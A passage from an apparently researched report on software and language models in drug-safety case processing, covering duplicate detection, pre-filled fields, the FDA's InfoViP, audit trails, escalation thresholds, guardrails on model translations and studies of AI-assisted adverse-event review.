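The reviewer may also see a panel of possible duplicates. In the same webinar, the FDA described a program that converts each narrative into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.87 for confirmed duplicates and 0.48 for non-duplicates. With a cut-off of 0.73, sensitivity and specificity were both 96%. The FDA suggested using the program to support expert review.

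Even with those figures, the panel would be unmanageable if the program compared every report with every other. A thousand reports make 499,500 pairs, and if nearly all are non-duplicates, a 4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20,000. Duplicate-detection systems therefore usually discard obviously different pairs first, for example by comparing age and sex.

The panel should also show why two reports match. CIOMS describes a pair of Norwegian reports that a statistical program ranked as the most likely duplicates in its dataset. Human assessors at first doubted the match, because the ages and onset dates were close but different and none of the event terms matched exactly. The program had given a lot of weight to the six medicines that both reports listed, which patients rarely take together. Norway's regulator then confirmed that two physicians at the same hospital had reported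 the same incident.

### Accepting, correcting and signing off

For each field, the reviewer can accept the software's value, edit it or reject it. A well-designed program prompts the reviewer for a reason when they change something, usually from a short list with room for a comment. A reason such as "wrong date taken from source" helps the department find a recurring fault, but "other" is too vague to help. An "accept all" button saves time, but it lets a reviewer approve dozens of values with one click, without checking them.

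The case then goes to a second reviewer. In many departments, a quality checker looks for omissions and inconsistencies before the safety physician assesses seriousness, causality and expectedness (whether the product information already lists the event). The second reviewer needs the source document as well as the corrected form, because with the form alone they can check that the fields agree with each other but not that they match the letter.

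Sign-off locks that version of the case and releases it for submission. If the hospital later sends a biopsy result, the department creates a follow-up version and keeps the earlier one as a record of what the company knew when it first reported.

### How one company team tested pre-filled fields

CIOMS describes a proof of concept that used much of this design, with OpenAI's GPT-4 extracting the facts. The team first converted the source documents to a uniform format and removed personal details. A template listed the facts to extract, with hints about where to find them. A final step matched the model's answers to the permitted values for each field. Reviewers saw the pre-filled fields and a redacted copy of the source with the key terms highlighted, and checked every extracted value.

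To measure the time saved, the team randomly assigned four experienced professionals to process cases either by hand or with pre-filled fields. Pre-filling reduced the time per case by an estimated 39%, or about 20 minutes, which implies roughly 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the software. With only four people, though, one unusually fast or slow worker could account for much of the difference.

Reviewers corrected an average of 2.4 of the 69.4 data points extracted per case, or about 3.5%, which counts only the errors they noticed. In the team's separate measure of extraction quality, match scores ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical-study cases but from 60% to 100% for cases from patient support programmes. A score of 60% is hard to reconcile with so few corrections. The timing test used selected cases, and trivial differences in wording can lower a match score, which may explain the gap.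 Overlooked errors could also explain it, but the reported results don't include a count of errors left in the finished cases.

### The FDA's Information Visualization Platform

The FDA's Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) is for the agency's safety evaluators, who may have to read hundreds of reports about the same medicine. The FDA and its academic partners developed a prototype between September 2018 and December 2019, after asking evaluators how they worked and which time-consuming tasks they wanted to automate. The prototype brought together adverse-event reports, product labels and published articles, which evaluators otherwise had to consult separately.

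One of its three main functions is drawing a timeline from each narrative, according to *Official* (Eglovitch, 2024), a report for RAPS. For the woman who vomited blood, the timeline might show the start of the painkiller, the bleed about two weeks later and the hospital admission. A reviewer can see this sequence at a glance, even if the narrative describes the admission first and the painkiller three paragraphs later. But an event without a date has no natural place on a timeline, so the display may leave out something important.

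InfoViP also highlights relevant text in the narrative in different colours. A program called ETHER (Event-based Text-mining of Health Electronic Records) finds this text. According to CIOMS, the highlighting helps reviewers concentrate on information related to a possible signal, and they can still read the full narrative.

Another function sorts reports by whether they contain enough information for a causality assessment, and explains its selections. The developers concluded that the sorting would work best if the program first identified the reports with the poorest information, then looked among the rest for those most likely to describe a strong relationship between the medicine and the event. The second step is close to the causality ranking that FDA reviewers resisted.

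InfoViP displays possible duplicates in groups, using a program that, according to CIOMS, had screened more than 30 million past reports by July 2025 and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day. The program chooses the most representative report in each group as the "reference case" and marks the others as duplicates. An evaluator studying a particular medicine can confirm or change that choice for reports in the case series. Nobody can do this for all 30 million reports, so the program processes the whole database without human review. The agency did not yet have a solid plan for checking the program's quality in routine use.

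Published evaluations of the platform are limited. The FDA's project summary reports that evaluators' comments were positive overall and the developers acted on most of their suggestions, but it gives no figures for time saved or errors avoided. CIOMS credits the platform with speeding up review, also without a measurement. Ball and colleagues reported that FDA reviewers were at first slow to accept the agency's software tools, despite having helped to design them, so praise for a prototype is a poor guide to everyday use. Testers of another timeline prototype for drug-safety work also liked it and asked to keep it, but they were no faster than with their usual tools, and the data they collected were no more complete.

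It is also unclear when InfoViP came into regular use. Eglovitch says it launched in 2022, but the government's 2024 AI inventory listed it as unfinished. The inventory entry, HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*, also recorded no authority to operate, the formal security approval for a federal system. A limited pilot in 2022 would explain both accounts. CIOMS later described the review of duplicate groups in case series as fully implemented.

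InfoViP's data source is also changing. The ASCO Post's *FDA Consolidates Systems Into One Cohesive Adverse Event Monitoring Tool* reported that the agency would move all historical adverse-event data to AEMS and shut down several older systems. InfoViP was designed around the old drug database, so evaluators can keep using it only if it is connected to AEMS.

### One wrong date on six displays

Suppose a family doctor writes to a company about a 54-year-old man with liver injury. The second paragraph of the letter says he began the company's antifungal tablets on 2 March. On 30 March he felt exhausted and noticed his urine was dark. On 13 April he was in hospital with jaundice, and a blood test showed a liver enzyme at 20 times the normal limit. The hospital stopped the tablets that day, and his results improved over the next two weeks. An attached medication list includes the line "antifungal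 tablets, 250 mg daily, prescribed 6 April". This was a repeat prescription, but the software enters 6 April as his start date.

The man's symptoms actually began 28 days after his first tablet, which is plausible for liver injury caused by a medicine. With the wrong date, they appear to begin a week before treatment. His score on the Naranjo scale's timing question then drops from plus two to minus one. If his other answers add up to three points, his total falls from five ("probable") to two ("possible"). A physician relying on clinical judgement might rule the medicine out entirely, since it can't cause symptoms that came before it.

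| Display | What the reviewer sees | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Completed form with medicines and events on separate tabs | Start date 6 April on one tab, onset 30 March on another | Hides the error, because each date looks reasonable by itself |
| Link from the start date to its source | The medication list, with the 6 April line highlighted | Hides the error unless the reviewer notices the word "prescribed" |
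| Summary written from the extracted fields | A statement that symptoms began before treatment | Hides the error by presenting it as a finding |
| Timeline drawn from the extracted fields | Treatment starting after the dark urine | Exposes a strange sequence, but not which date is wrong |
| Full letter with every mention of the medicine highlighted | Both 2 March and 6 April | Exposes the error if the reviewer reads both passages |
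| Conflict marker | Two possible start dates, each with its source | Exposes the error directly |

The link is the most misleading of these displays, because a careful reviewer who follows it finds a line with the right medicine and the right date. That line records a prescription on 6 April, but the patient may not have taken the first dose that day. Linking to the surrounding text, or to every passage about the medicine's dates, would be safer than linking to one sentence.

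The timeline works here partly by luck. If the software had entered 9 March, the display would have shown treatment followed three weeks later by symptoms, which looks normal. An automatic rule that flags any event before the start of treatment has the same weakness. Even when the timeline looks odd, one reviewer may go back to the letter while another concludes that the antifungal did not cause the symptoms. The timeline would help more if it plotted every dated mention in the letter instead of just the final field values.

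### The audit record

Suppose a pharmacist spots the conflict and corrects the date. Six months later, an inspector asks why the company considered the antifungal a probable cause when its software had put the start of treatment after the symptoms. A minimal record of the case would contain these entries:

| Time | Person or program | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May, 09:12 | Intake software, model version 4.2, template version 11 | Start date 6 April, taken from line 3 of the medication list |
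| 5 May, 14:40 | Pharmacist A | Start date changed to 2 March. Reason: second paragraph of letter; 6 April was a repeat prescription |
| 6 May, 10:05 | Physician B | Causality assessed as probable, after reading the letter and the change |
| 6 May, 10:20 | Physician B | Signed as medical reviewer; first version of the case locked |

US rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, already require much of this. Systems must keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped records of when an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry, and the new value must not obscure the old one. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. However, the rules date from 1997 and do not specifically address which model produced a suggestion.

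A model's version number isn't enough to reconstruct its output. In the GPT-4 workflow, changing the extraction template or the rules that matched answers to fields could also alter the date. The department should therefore record the versions of the model, template and rules, along with the model's settings and the MedDRA version. It also needs the document as the model received it, because redaction or translation may have changed the original.

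The department also has to store the output itself. CIOMS defines non-deterministic AI as a system that may give different outputs for the same input, and many language models behave this way. An inspector who runs the same model on the same letter may get 2 March, which would not show what the pharmacist saw on 5 May. For the same reason, the record should include the passages the screen highlighted and any warning it displayed.

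CIOMS recommends keeping the human decision together with its explanation, partly so that regulators can inspect why someone selected or rejected a case as a signal. This fits practice at the FDA, where reviewers already write a summary of why they included particular reports in a case series. A company doing the same would record reasons for important acceptances as well as for changes. Otherwise, if a pharmacist accepted 6 April in the antifungal case, the only record of that decision would be a click.

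Even a complete record can't prove that the reviewer read the letter, but it can show whether they opened the source document and how long the case was on the screen. If someone accepted 69 fields in 40 seconds, they probably didn't compare them with a four-page letter. A long interval is weaker evidence that they did, because they may have been away from the screen.

### Triggers in the hospital record

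Hospital software searches patients' records for signs of possible harm, known as triggers. These include a dose of the opioid antidote naloxone, very low blood sugar, a sharp rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney damage) and the sudden stopping of a medicine.

A trigger is only a reason to look, so a reviewer has to open the chart to find out what happened. For example, naloxone may have been given to reverse a heroin overdose that happened before the patient reached hospital, in which case the hospital's medicines did no harm.

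The historical model for this work is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, introduced in 2003. Hospitals apply it to a random sample of discharged patients' records. Two trained reviewers, commonly nurses or pharmacists, each examine the same record independently for up to 20 minutes. They look for triggers from a fixed list and, when they find one, read only the relevant part of the record to see whether the patient was harmed.

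The reviewers then compare their findings and present them to a physician, who confirms whether each was an adverse event and how severe the harm was, from temporary harm needing treatment to death. The physician works mainly from the reviewers' summary and can ask questions or consult the record, but does not normally repeat the search, so an event that both reviewers missed is unlikely to reach the physician. The tool counts harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, and hospitals use the results to track their adverse-event rate.

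An electronic version can run while the patient is still on the ward. Suppose the software flags a man whose INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, has risen above 6. The pharmacist's screen should show the trigger, the trend in his results, his medicines and the recent notes. She sees that he takes warfarin, which prevents clots, and that four days ago he started an antibiotic known to strengthen warfarin's effect. A high INR is dangerous but is not itself an injury, so she checks for bleeding and finds a nurse's note about black stools. She calls the ward immediately, and a physician treats the patient and later confirms the adverse event.

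The pharmacist needs more options than yes or no, because she may decide that there was no harm, that the harm had another cause, that she needs more information, or that a physician must see the patient now. Her answers help the hospital improve its triggers. For example, if most naloxone alerts come from overdoses outside hospital, it can exclude doses given in the ambulance. The record should keep the pharmacist's and physician's findings separate so that later readers can see where the two disagreed.

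Fixed triggers work well for laboratory results and medicine orders but miss harm that appears only in the notes. If a doctor writes "itchy rash after second dose, changed antibiotic", there may be no abnormal test result or antidote order to set off a trigger. A language model can process such notes and flag a possible event, so the first reviewer would see a suspected reaction instead of a trigger. The model may also flag a rash from 2015 as new, or flag "no rash" as a rash.

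Doctors often copy text from the previous day's note, so a sentence about a rash may appear in the chart for six days after the rash has gone. A program that treats each copy as new information could give the wrong onset date or count one rash as several events. The reviewer's screen should therefore link to the first mention, show who wrote that note and when, and label later copies.

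## When should the software hand a case to a clinician?

An escalation rule states when a case should pass from software to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one. For example, a hospital's software might send a warfarin patient's chart to a pharmacist when the patient's INR rises above 6. That rule depends only on the content of the record. With software that reads free text, a department can also escalate a case because the software is unsure of its output or because two assessments of the case disagree. Each kind of rule misses cases that another would catch, so a careful department will probably want all three.

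### Fixed clinical rules

A fixed clinical rule sends a case to a clinician because of what the case contains, regardless of the software's confidence score. Under such a rule, a reported death goes to a safety physician even if the software attributes it to the patient's cancer with near certainty, because few mistakes are worse than dismissing a death that the medicine caused.

Pregnancy needs a rule because the first report often describes no harm. Someone has to judge whether the woman took the medicine when it could affect the fetus, and arrange follow-up after the due date because the outcome may be months away. Some medicines also have a pregnancy prevention programme, which EMA and HMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) describe as a combination of measures to reduce the risk to the fetus. (HMA, the Heads of Medicines Agencies, is the network of Europe's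 national regulators.) A pregnancy in a woman taking one of these medicines suggests that the programme has failed, even if the baby is healthy.

For other events, a company can borrow two lists from the EMA. The shorter one, of designated medical events, covers conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to RAPS, it had 62 items when the agency released it, including liver failure, anaphylactic shock, blindness and pancreatitis. EMA's *Signal management* describes the list as a safety net. Regulators pay special attention to reports of these events regardless of the statistics, so one report of liver failure can be worth reading even if the medicine's reporting ratio is unremarkable. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population and problems specific to one product. If it didn't cover stomach bleeding, a company selling the invented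 painkiller would have to add that to its own rules.

The other list, of important medical events, is broader and helps people decide whether a case is serious. EMA's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) offers it as guidance only, and it would be a poor automatic filter by itself because of what it leaves out. It omits surgical procedures, including liver transplants, because coders normally enter the underlying disease as well. It also omits most signs and symptoms, and isolated abnormal results such as raised magnesium. Anaemia that requires a blood transfusion counts as serious, but neither "anaemia" nor "blood transfusion" is on the list, so someone has to see the two terms together and recognise that the case is serious.

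The case of the man with liver injury from the antifungal shows the same gap. His hospital admission would have made his case serious. But if his doctor had sent a report two weeks earlier, with only exhaustion, dark urine and a raised liver enzyme, none of the three would have met the list's criteria. A clinician would probably have recognised the combination at once.

Fixed rules give the same result for the same input, and an inspector can read them. But they can fail when an earlier step is wrong. If the software codes vomited blood as "vomiting", a rule for bleeding will not fire, and a high confidence score for the wrong term won't reveal the mistake.

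### Uncertainty rules and how departments set thresholds

Under an uncertainty rule, the software abstains, leaving the decision to a person, when its confidence in an answer is low or the input is unlike anything in its training data. CIOMS describes this as a middle course between software that only prepares cases and software that runs almost by itself. Unusual input needs a separate check, because a program trained on typed letters about adults may give a high confidence score to its reading of a handwritten note about a newborn.

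A department has to choose the score at which the software stops deciding. In theory the choice follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs a clinician, *M* the cost of missing such a case and *c* the cost of a needless review. Escalation is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + M)

If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a needless review, the department should escalate any report with more than a 1% probability of being a case. The right threshold also depends on what happens after the software flags something. In duplicate detection, for example, CIOMS says a department can flag suspected pairs generously if a person checks each one, but should be more cautious if the software removes duplicates automatically.

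Nobody can put an exact figure on *M*, so a department will usually start from a target sensitivity, such as finding 99% of the cases that need a clinician. Clinicians label a set of past cases that the developers did not use to build the software. The department runs the software on them, lowers the threshold until it reaches the target, and counts how many other cases the software escalates. The test set must be large. If it contains 300 cases that need a clinician and the software misses three, the estimated sensitivity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.1% to 99.8%, so the software could be missing nearly 3% of such cases.

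The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that of 1,000 cases scored at 2%, about 20 should turn out to need a clinician. If 60 do, a department with a threshold of 3% would leave all 1,000 unread although their true risk was 6%. A threshold chosen from labelled cases depends less on calibration, because the scores only need to put cases in roughly the right order. But it may stop working when a vendor updates the model or the mix of reports changes. CIOMS recommends that after a modification, reviewers concentrate their checks on the cases it affects.

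### Why a language model's confidence can mislead

One common way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask it how sure it is. If it answers "95%", it generated that number by predicting plausible text, as it did the rest of its answer, and not from a count of how often similar answers were correct. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a narrative review, makes the related point that the output of these models lacks the statistical grounding of a model trained to predict a defined clinical outcome.

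The other way is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These are real probabilities, but they describe the wording. If "liver injury" and "hepatic injury" are equally good, the model may split its probability between them and appear unsure of a fact it has right. It may also give a very high probability to 6 April as the antifungal's start date, because that date does appear beside the medicine's name in the document.

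Fluent wording can also make it hard to see how little evidence supports an answer. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on drug-induced liver injury, warns that giving a model access to published evidence does not settle whether it should answer. The model may cite real records but overstate what they show, or, without such records, treat the lack of evidence as reassurance. A rule for when the model should decline to judge causality should therefore check whether the report contains the necessary facts, such as treatment dates, as well as how confident the model appears.

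*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a clinical review, recommends that hospitals send every alert to a clinician and never change a patient's medicines automatically. For instance, a warning about metoprolol taken with verapamil, two medicines that slow the heart, would go to a pharmacist for confirmation. In support, the review cites evidence that GPT-4, now an old model, missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated cases. That is a good reason to distrust the model, but having clinicians confirm alerts would not have caught those errors, because a missed interaction produces no alert.

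### What three guardrails caught and missed

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of such safeguards in drug safety. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in July 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The drug company GSK funded the work and employed most of the researchers.

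The model had to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives for safety staff to analyse. Each report combined free text with structured fields such as the patient's age, the seriousness criteria and the suspected medicine, so the model had to put the fields into prose as well as translate. The researchers trained three language models on general translation examples and on about 131,000 GSK reports in Japanese, German, French and Spanish. The reports were paired with English summaries written by a contractor's staff. The researchers chose mt5-xl, a multilingual model that predicted the reference translations far better than the other two.

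They then had safety experts review its output for 210 Japanese cases, prioritizing serious ones. Two experts assessed each translation independently, and the review program automatically sent disagreements to a senior expert. In the final verdicts, only 73 translations (35%) were clinically accurate. Errors in a drug's name or details appeared in 60% of translations, wrong dates or times in 64%, and wrong or missing events or outcomes in 71%. The preprint's text gives slightly lower figures for these three errors than its table does. Bilingual experts judged that only 60% of the contractor's English versions adequately captured the Japanese original.

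A current model would probably translate better, but the guardrails (automatic checks placed around the model) are still informative because a department could add them to a newer model. Hakim and colleagues distinguish hard guardrails, which give a yes-or-no result, from soft ones, which give a degree of suspicion.

The soft guardrail at intake looked for documents that were probably not case reports. It turned each document into a list of numbers, as one of the FDA's duplicate-detection programs does, and measured how far that list was from those of the most similar reports in the training data. The test used 80 genuine reports and 25 intruders. With three exceptions, the intruders generally scored as more unusual than the genuine reports. The area under the curve was 0.80, which means a randomly chosen intruder would score higher than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time.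 The test was fairly easy because 14 of the intruders were Wikipedia articles and only seven were fake reports in a realistic format.

Hakim and colleagues suggest that a company could use the score either to discard a document automatically or to flag it for review. Discarding seems dangerous because the first report of a new and strange reaction, which a safety department especially needs to keep, may also look unlike anything in the training data.

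The hard guardrail targeted invented drug names, which the researchers treat as a "never event", an error serious and preventable enough that it should never happen. The program searched the Japanese and English texts for every term in GSK's drug dictionary and in MedDRA. If a drug or event in one text had no match in the other, the program took the case out of normal processing so that a person or further software could correct it. In a random sample of 20 reviewed cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented.

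That result is encouraging but rests on very few cases. Even if all 20 had contained an invented name, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in seven. The program also missed some misspelt drug names because the translation spelt them correctly elsewhere, which was enough for a match. For adverse events, it often found mismatches even in the human translations, perhaps because event terms contain so many ordinary words. Using those mismatches to decide which cases to escalate would send many sound translations to a reviewer. The program also checks only whether a name is present, so it would miss a wrong dose or start date.

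The last guardrail highlighted individual words about which the model was uncertain. It used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. The screen marked the most uncertain 10%, 5% and 1% of tokens in progressively darker shades of red, so a reviewer could check those first.

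However, when the researchers averaged entropy over whole cases, clinically accurate translations had higher entropy than inaccurate ones (adjusted p = 0.0031), which is the opposite of what such a display relies on. The same pattern appeared for drug errors. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. Repetition might also explain part of the pattern, since some faulty translations repeated information and repeated text is easy to predict. A case average doesn't show whether the red words within a case were the wrong ones, and the preprint offers only one illustrated example of that. On this evidence, a department that escalated only the high-entropy cases would tend to send its physicians the more accurate translations.

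The researchers also argue for removing some errors before anyone reads the output, because a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember that name as part of the case. The study didn't test this, but if they are right, the software should block a translation that fails the name check and show the reviewer the source instead.

### Disagreement rules

A disagreement rule escalates a case when two assessments differ. CIOMS mentions running an independent model alongside the main one, either continuously or as an occasional check. If one program classifies a case as serious and the other doesn't, a person decides. The rule doesn't rely on either program's confidence score, and it can expose an error that one program made with high confidence, unless the other made the same error.

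The benefit of using two programs depends on how independent they are. Suppose 300 cases need a clinician and each program misses 15. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same case less than once on average. If they learned from the same past decisions, they may miss nearly the same 15, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. A second program also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of the cases that don't need a clinician, and their errors are unrelated, together they will flag 19% of those cases.

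If the software marks an event non-serious but a case processor thinks it is serious, the processor can reasonably upgrade it alone, because the worst result is an unnecessary early report. A second person should confirm any downgrade, because it may delay or end the case's review. CIOMS also warns against experienced reviewers dismissing a surprising output that is correct.

A rule that escalates every disagreement about causality would escalate a great many cases, since the FDA's three adjudicators disagreed so often. A department would do better to escalate only disagreements that could change what it does next.

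### Levels of escalation and their deadlines

In a company, a case can go from the processor to a safety physician, then to the signal team, and then to the regulator. Some of these steps have legal deadlines.

| Level | Typical reason to escalate further | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Case processor | Death, pregnancy, a listed event, low confidence or a conflict in the record | In the EU, the company must submit a serious case within 15 days and a non-serious one within 90 |
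| Safety physician | Several similar cases, or one striking case with no better explanation | The same 15 or 90 days, with no extra time for medical review |
| Signal team | Evidence of a new or changed risk | In the EU, three working days to notify regulators once the company recognises an urgent "emerging safety issue" |
| Regulator | A risk that may require a warning or restriction | In the EU, usually 30 days to confirm or reject a signal that has passed its first check |

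The limits for the signal team and the regulator come from EU guidance in effect since November 2017, which the EMA planned to update after a 2025 change in the law. The trade site Pharma Now explains that the EU's 15-day rule covers serious cases from anywhere, while its 90-day rule covers only non-serious cases that occur in the EU. The US also allows 15 calendar days, but for events that are both serious and unexpected; companies include most other reports in periodic submissions. In clinical trials, the limit falls to seven days for unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening. The EMA emails companies monthly on how well they have met its deadlines.

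The EU clock starts when anyone in the company learns the minimum facts that make a report valid. If a doctor tells a sales representative about a case of liver failure on a Friday and she passes it on the following Wednesday, the safety department has lost five days. If the case then waits four days in the software's queue and three in the physician's, only three of the 15 days remain to question the hospital. The physician shouldn't hold the report until the hospital replies, because the company can submit what it knows and send a follow-up version later. It also helps to set an internal deadline, for example by having the program classify a doubtful case as serious if no one has settled it by day ten.

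The signal team works with groups of cases, so it needs a way to receive an important single case without waiting for the statistics. In Europe, a signal that reaches the regulators may go to the EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. According to the EMA, the committee can decide that no action is needed, ask for more data or a new study, or recommend action ranging from a change to the product information to urgent restrictions.

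The time limit for escalating a case is shorter in hospitals. A pharmacist who found black stools recorded in a warfarin patient's notes called the ward immediately, because the limit depended on how long the patient could safely go on bleeding.

### A worked example: 10,000 reports a month

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 300 need a physician. It can run the same software at a higher or lower threshold, and each escalated case takes the physician six minutes.

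| | Higher threshold: 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Lower threshold: 99% sensitivity, 70% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases that need a physician and reach one | 285 | 297 |
| Needless escalations | 970 | 2,910 |
| Total escalated | 1,255 | 3,207 |
| Cases missed | 15 | 3 |
| Share of escalated cases that need a physician | 23% | 9% |
| Physician time per month | 126 hours | 321 hours |

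Lowering the threshold finds 12 more cases but takes 195 more hours, or about 16 hours for each additional case. One full-time physician could manage the shorter queue, while the longer one would require about two.

Of the 1,952 reports between the two thresholds, only 12 (0.6%) need a physician. By the cost formula, the lower threshold makes sense if missing one of those cases is worse than roughly 160 needless reviews. That seems plausible for a fatal reaction to a new medicine but not for a well-known rash. The company could therefore use the lower threshold for medicines in their first years on the market and the higher one for older products. Either way, finding the cases still missed would require separately checking the reports the software screened out.

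### Why escalating too much also fails

The calculation assumes that the company hires enough physicians and that they read later cases as carefully as early ones. If the company lowers the threshold without adding staff, physicians have about two minutes and 20 seconds per case instead of six minutes. If they still take six minutes, the queue grows by about 65 cases a day. Within roughly ten days, a newly escalated case would wait 15 days for a physician, which is the EU's entire time limit for a serious report.

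Even a small loss of attention can cancel the benefit. Suppose the physicians recognise 95% of the important cases in the shorter queue, or about 271 of 285. To do as well in the longer queue, they would have to recognise at least 91% of 297, so if their success rate fell by more than four percentage points, the more sensitive setting would leave more cases undetected. Some fall is plausible, because fewer than one in ten cases in the longer queue are important. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are very rare, although 9% is not rare by the standards of that research.

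The best measurements of this problem come from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and duplicate medicines. A 2006 research review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that staff at a large US hospital had overridden 73% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years.

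Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the figure varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for alerts about duplicate medicines, but only about 2% for alerts that suggested a different medicine because of poor kidney function. The same people received both the useful and the useless warnings through the same system.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alerts accumulate. In a 2017 study of US primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit. It also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. They found no evidence that workload itself had an effect.

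In these studies, alerts interrupt doctors while they are treating patients. A safety physician mainly reads escalated cases, has no patient waiting, and can't dismiss a case with a click, so the override rates probably don't carry over directly. Differences between types of alert are likely to matter in both settings. A department should record how often each escalation rule leads a physician to change something, and whether an independent reader agrees when the physician changes nothing. It can then remove rules that almost never matter, except those for events such as death, where it accepts many needless reviews to catch one mistake.

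The company in the example could also have a pharmacist screen the 1,952 extra reports first. At two minutes per report, this would take about 65 hours a month, and the physician would see only the few that the pharmacist passed on. The saving depends on whether the pharmacist can pick out 12 important cases from almost 2,000 at that speed. The company would have to test this with cases whose answers it already knew.

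## Do clinicians review adverse events better with AI assistance?

Researchers have rarely compared people reviewing adverse events with and without software. The two most direct comparisons come from the same Boston hospital network, and both concern immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer medicines that free the immune system to attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy organs. In both studies, reviewers with a language model's help worked faster, according to their own reports or recorded times, agreed with each other far more often, and were somewhat more accurate. However, neither study shows how reviewers did when the model was wrong, and neither tested safety physicians reviewing case reports.

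### Skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy

Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, studied skin reactions to these medicines. These reactions are hard to find in hospital records because they take many forms, have many other possible causes, and often appear in notes from several visits.

The researchers randomly selected 160 patients and collected their notes from two weeks before treatment until about 27 months after the first dose. Two pairs of non-dermatologists, all trained by a dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients, decided whether each patient had developed a skin reaction to the treatment. One pair read the notes unaided. For the other pair, software retrieved the relevant passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed a yes or no, and a second "critic" step checked that proposal. These reviewers saw the recommendation with the supporting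 excerpts and could accept or change it. The researchers used a specialist dermatologist's own reading of the charts as the reference.

| | Unassisted pair | Assisted pair | Software alone (100 patients) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.76 | 0.86 | – |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 | – |

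These figures imply that about 55 of the 160 patients had a skin reaction. An unassisted reviewer would miss about 12 of them and an assisted reviewer about five, while false alarms would fall from roughly 14 to eight. This improvement would be useful in a hospital if the software caused it.

The main reason to doubt the result is that the two pairs were different people. Lu and colleagues don't say that they assigned reviewers at random, and with only two people in each group, one unusually careful reviewer could account for much of the difference. They also don't give the reviewers' professions, so it isn't clear that all four were clinicians. Having 160 patients makes each reviewer's score more precise, but we still can't tell how another reviewer would have done.

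The rise in kappa is also hard to interpret because both assisted reviewers saw the same recommendation for each patient. They would have agreed more even if they had simply accepted it every time. A smaller problem is that neither raw agreement figure, 76.5% or 92.6%, is possible with 160 patients. Some charts may have lacked a second reading, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The reviewers estimated their average time per chart in a survey after the study; nobody timed them. According to the abstract, assistance cut this time by about half, but according to a figure legend, the average was 15 minutes without assistance and 10 with it, a reduction of one-third.

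Lu and colleagues also conclude that the assisted reviewers outperformed the model alone. That comparison uses the software's results on only 100 patients, whom they call a holdout set, meaning data kept back from development. But according to the methods section, they refined the prompts in ten rounds on what appears to be the same sample, before they built the final pipeline. The comparison could therefore be wrong in either direction, because tuning on the test cases would make the software look better than it is, and testing an unfinished version would make it look worse.

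The specialist's reading could also be wrong. If the software found a rash that the specialist had overlooked in two years of notes, a reviewer who correctly accepted the finding would lose a mark.

### A randomized trial with research staff

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a crossover trial in which each participant reviewed some notes with AI assistance and others without it. This design avoided the problem of comparing different people. The researchers randomized the order of the two methods and which set of notes participants reviewed with each. The 17 participants were 16 clinical research coordinators, who collect and record data for trials, and one research nurse.

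Each participant reviewed 20 notes for six immune reactions, including inflammation of the heart, lungs and liver. For each reaction, they recorded its severity grade, from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), whether the treating clinician attributed it to the immunotherapy, and how certain that clinician was. They therefore did not assess causality themselves.

| | Manual review | Assisted review |
|---|---:|---:|
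| Median time per note | 7 min 8 s | 4 min 2 s |
| Notes with all six current grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual current grades correct | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Individual current attributions correct | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Agreement on current grades, note set A (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, note set B (alpha) | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The time saving is the firmest result, because the researchers measured it from screen recordings. They estimated that assistance saved 2.71 minutes per note (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.89), after allowing for repeated measurements of the same people. Some of this saving may come from the screen design. Participants entered answers in a spreadsheet in the manual condition, while in the assisted condition they used a purpose-built program with keyboard shortcuts as well as suggestions and highlighted evidence. A fairer test of the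 AI would have used the same program in both conditions and switched off the suggestions in one.

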